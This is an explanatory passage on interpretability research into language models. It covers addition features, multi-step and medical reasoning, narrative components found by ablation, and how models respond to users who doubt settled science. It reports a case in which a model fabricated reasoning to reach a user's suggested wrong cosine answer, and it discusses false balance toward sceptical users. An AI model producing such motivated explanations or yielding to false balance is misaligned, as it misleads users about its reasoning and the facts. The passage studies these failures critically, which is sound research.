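The example shows that a model's fluent explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of how it reached that answer. But the model does have a working method for adding, made up of the two routes, and it uses part of this method even where nobody has asked for a sum. In one academic citation, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 became active. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9,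 the prediction changed to 1998.

The example also provides little evidence about whether a model has learned causes in the world. If a model attributes a rise in employment to monopsony, that explanation may be true of the labour market even if the model reached its prediction in another way.

Self-explanations can be wrong in a more harmful way. In another test, the model had to calculate the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, its written reasoning consistently arrived at those. In its summary of the research, Anthropic describes this concern as "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

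Other examples from the same study suggest that models do more than recite. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. The model therefore combined two facts, although a direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed to its original answer.

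A medical example comes closer to causal reasoning. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, and the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't mention it. When researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. It had gone from the symptoms to a likely cause, and from that cause to another symptom. But this was a textbook case, and the model could have learned each of these links from medical writing.

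These examples were all selected from cases where the analysis worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does.

### Components that respond to stories

Measurements of style show how much narrative a model writes, but not whether it has internal components for narrative. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for such components in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used base models, so whatever they found came from pretraining.

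The researchers used language models to score 13,530 passages from 1 to 5 on how consistently they follow a character, how clearly events follow one another and how vivid a world they create. A passage's "narrativity" is the average of its three scores. The researchers then searched for attention heads (which move information between words), neurons and features whose activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. Between 0.1% and 0.6% of each model's features met this standard.

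Correlation does not show that a model uses a component, so the researchers removed the selected components. They then measured how much worse each model became at predicting the next word in 394 other passages, which people had scored for narrativity. The table gives the correlation between this loss of accuracy and the narrativity scores.

| Components removed | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
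|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Neurons | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Features | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

When they removed random components instead, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.07. The selected neurons and features therefore matter more for predicting stories than for predicting text such as contracts and scientific abstracts.

Removing the features also changed what Llama wrote. GPT-2's writing was too incoherent for this test. Llama's score for following a character fell by 1.53 points, compared with 0.06 when the researchers removed random features. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact model wrote about a rider who hits a pothole and falls off. Without the features most closely tied to characters, it wrote that a repair requires patience and begins with identifying the problem. Removing the features made more of the texts repetitive,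 but the drop in narrativity remained when the researchers excluded those texts.

What the features represent is less clear. Automatic descriptions of some mention only punctuation and the ends of sentences. Removing the character features also disrupted the sequence of events more than removing the event features did, so the models don't seem to store characters and events separately.

The researchers also tested whether narrative components contribute to confabulation, which means inventing plausible details to fill a gap. If they do, removing them should make models favour true or well-supported answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after subtracting the effect of removing random features. An asterisk marks a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero.

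| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ending of an English story | −9.1* | −6.4* |
| Questions about events in personal blogs | −2.8* | −1.6* |
| Elementary science questions | +2.6* | −0.3 |
| *TruthfulQA*: truth or common misconception | +2.8* | +2.5* |
| FaithDial: reply faithful to supplied facts | −2.0* | −0.7 |
| BEGIN: reply supported by supplied text | +0.5 | +0.5 |

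The improvement on *TruthfulQA* fits the idea that narrative contributes to some falsehoods, but the improvement is small. The intact models scored 25.0% and 28.9%, little better than the 22.6% expected from guessing. Gemma became less faithful to supplied facts on FaithDial, which goes against the idea. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also measured which ready-made answer a model assigned a higher probability, not what it would write.

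In the study, the intact Llama averaged 1.78 for following a character when asked for an explanation and 4.05 when asked for a story, so the results don't show that models turn explanations into stories. Pretraining evidently gave the model components for narrative, but the model used them much less when the prompt asked for something else.

### Resistance to doubts about settled science

A model's internal activity may also show why it does or doesn't give in to a user who doubts established science. A model could give in by presenting a settled question as an open debate, which is called false balance. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how vaccines cause autism and gets the reply that the science is "complex and still debated".

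*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) found no such retreat in three open models that answered questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution. Cheon varied the user's attitude from neutral to strongly sceptical and counted phrases that assert the consensus, phrases that hedge and phrases that suggest false balance. He also trained probes to tell from the activations whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The table gives the results for climate change. Its last column is based on separate scores of how firmly the models asserted the consensus as a user's doubts grew over five messages.

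| Model | Change in consensus phrases under strong doubt | Accuracy of the probe | Change in firmness over five messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.119 | 100% | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.054 | 100% | −0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.002 | 72% | +0.17 |

Llama's rate of consensus phrases almost tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen's rate rose less and its tone softened, while Mistral's responses hardly changed. These results fit the view of models as consensus machines, but phrases that assert a consensus are not evidence for it, so a model could use more of them without giving the user a better reason to believe the science.

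Llama's firmness also depended on the subject. When a sceptical user repeated a myth about climate change, Llama asserted the consensus more than it did with a neutral user (+0.133), but it did so less when the myth was about vaccines (−0.050). Its average over the five messages also combines opposite changes, since it became firmer in correcting climate myths (+0.50) but less firm in stating the facts (−0.38).

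The phrase "robust for the wrong reasons" refers to Mistral. Cheon argues that Llama and Qwen detect the user's doubt and resist it, while Mistral keeps its answer because it never detects the doubt. Someone who saw only the answers might consider Mistral the steadiest of the three. Cheon expects this accidental robustness to fail in longer conversations or on other subjects.

The results only partly support this argument. Mistral changed over five messages, but it became firmer. Qwen lost the most, although the probe results would suggest that it is actively robust. Mistral's later reaction also shows that it can register doubt in some form, which the probe may have missed, as the first linear probes missed the Othello board. A more flexible probe did no better than guessing on Mistral, but the confidence intervals imply only about 50 test cases, too few to train such a probe reliably. The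 perfect scores for Llama and Qwen may mean only that the probe recognised the sceptical wording in the prompt.

To test whether Llama uses the signal, Cheon replaced its activations at one layer in a sceptical conversation with those from a neutral one. This restored the neutral behaviour in half of the cases, and in 83% of those where the two conversations had led to different behaviour. But the effect was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39), and he did not establish that the method could reliably change Llama's answers at all. He therefore relies mainly on the probes, which cannot show whether Llama's recognition of doubt caused its firmer replies.
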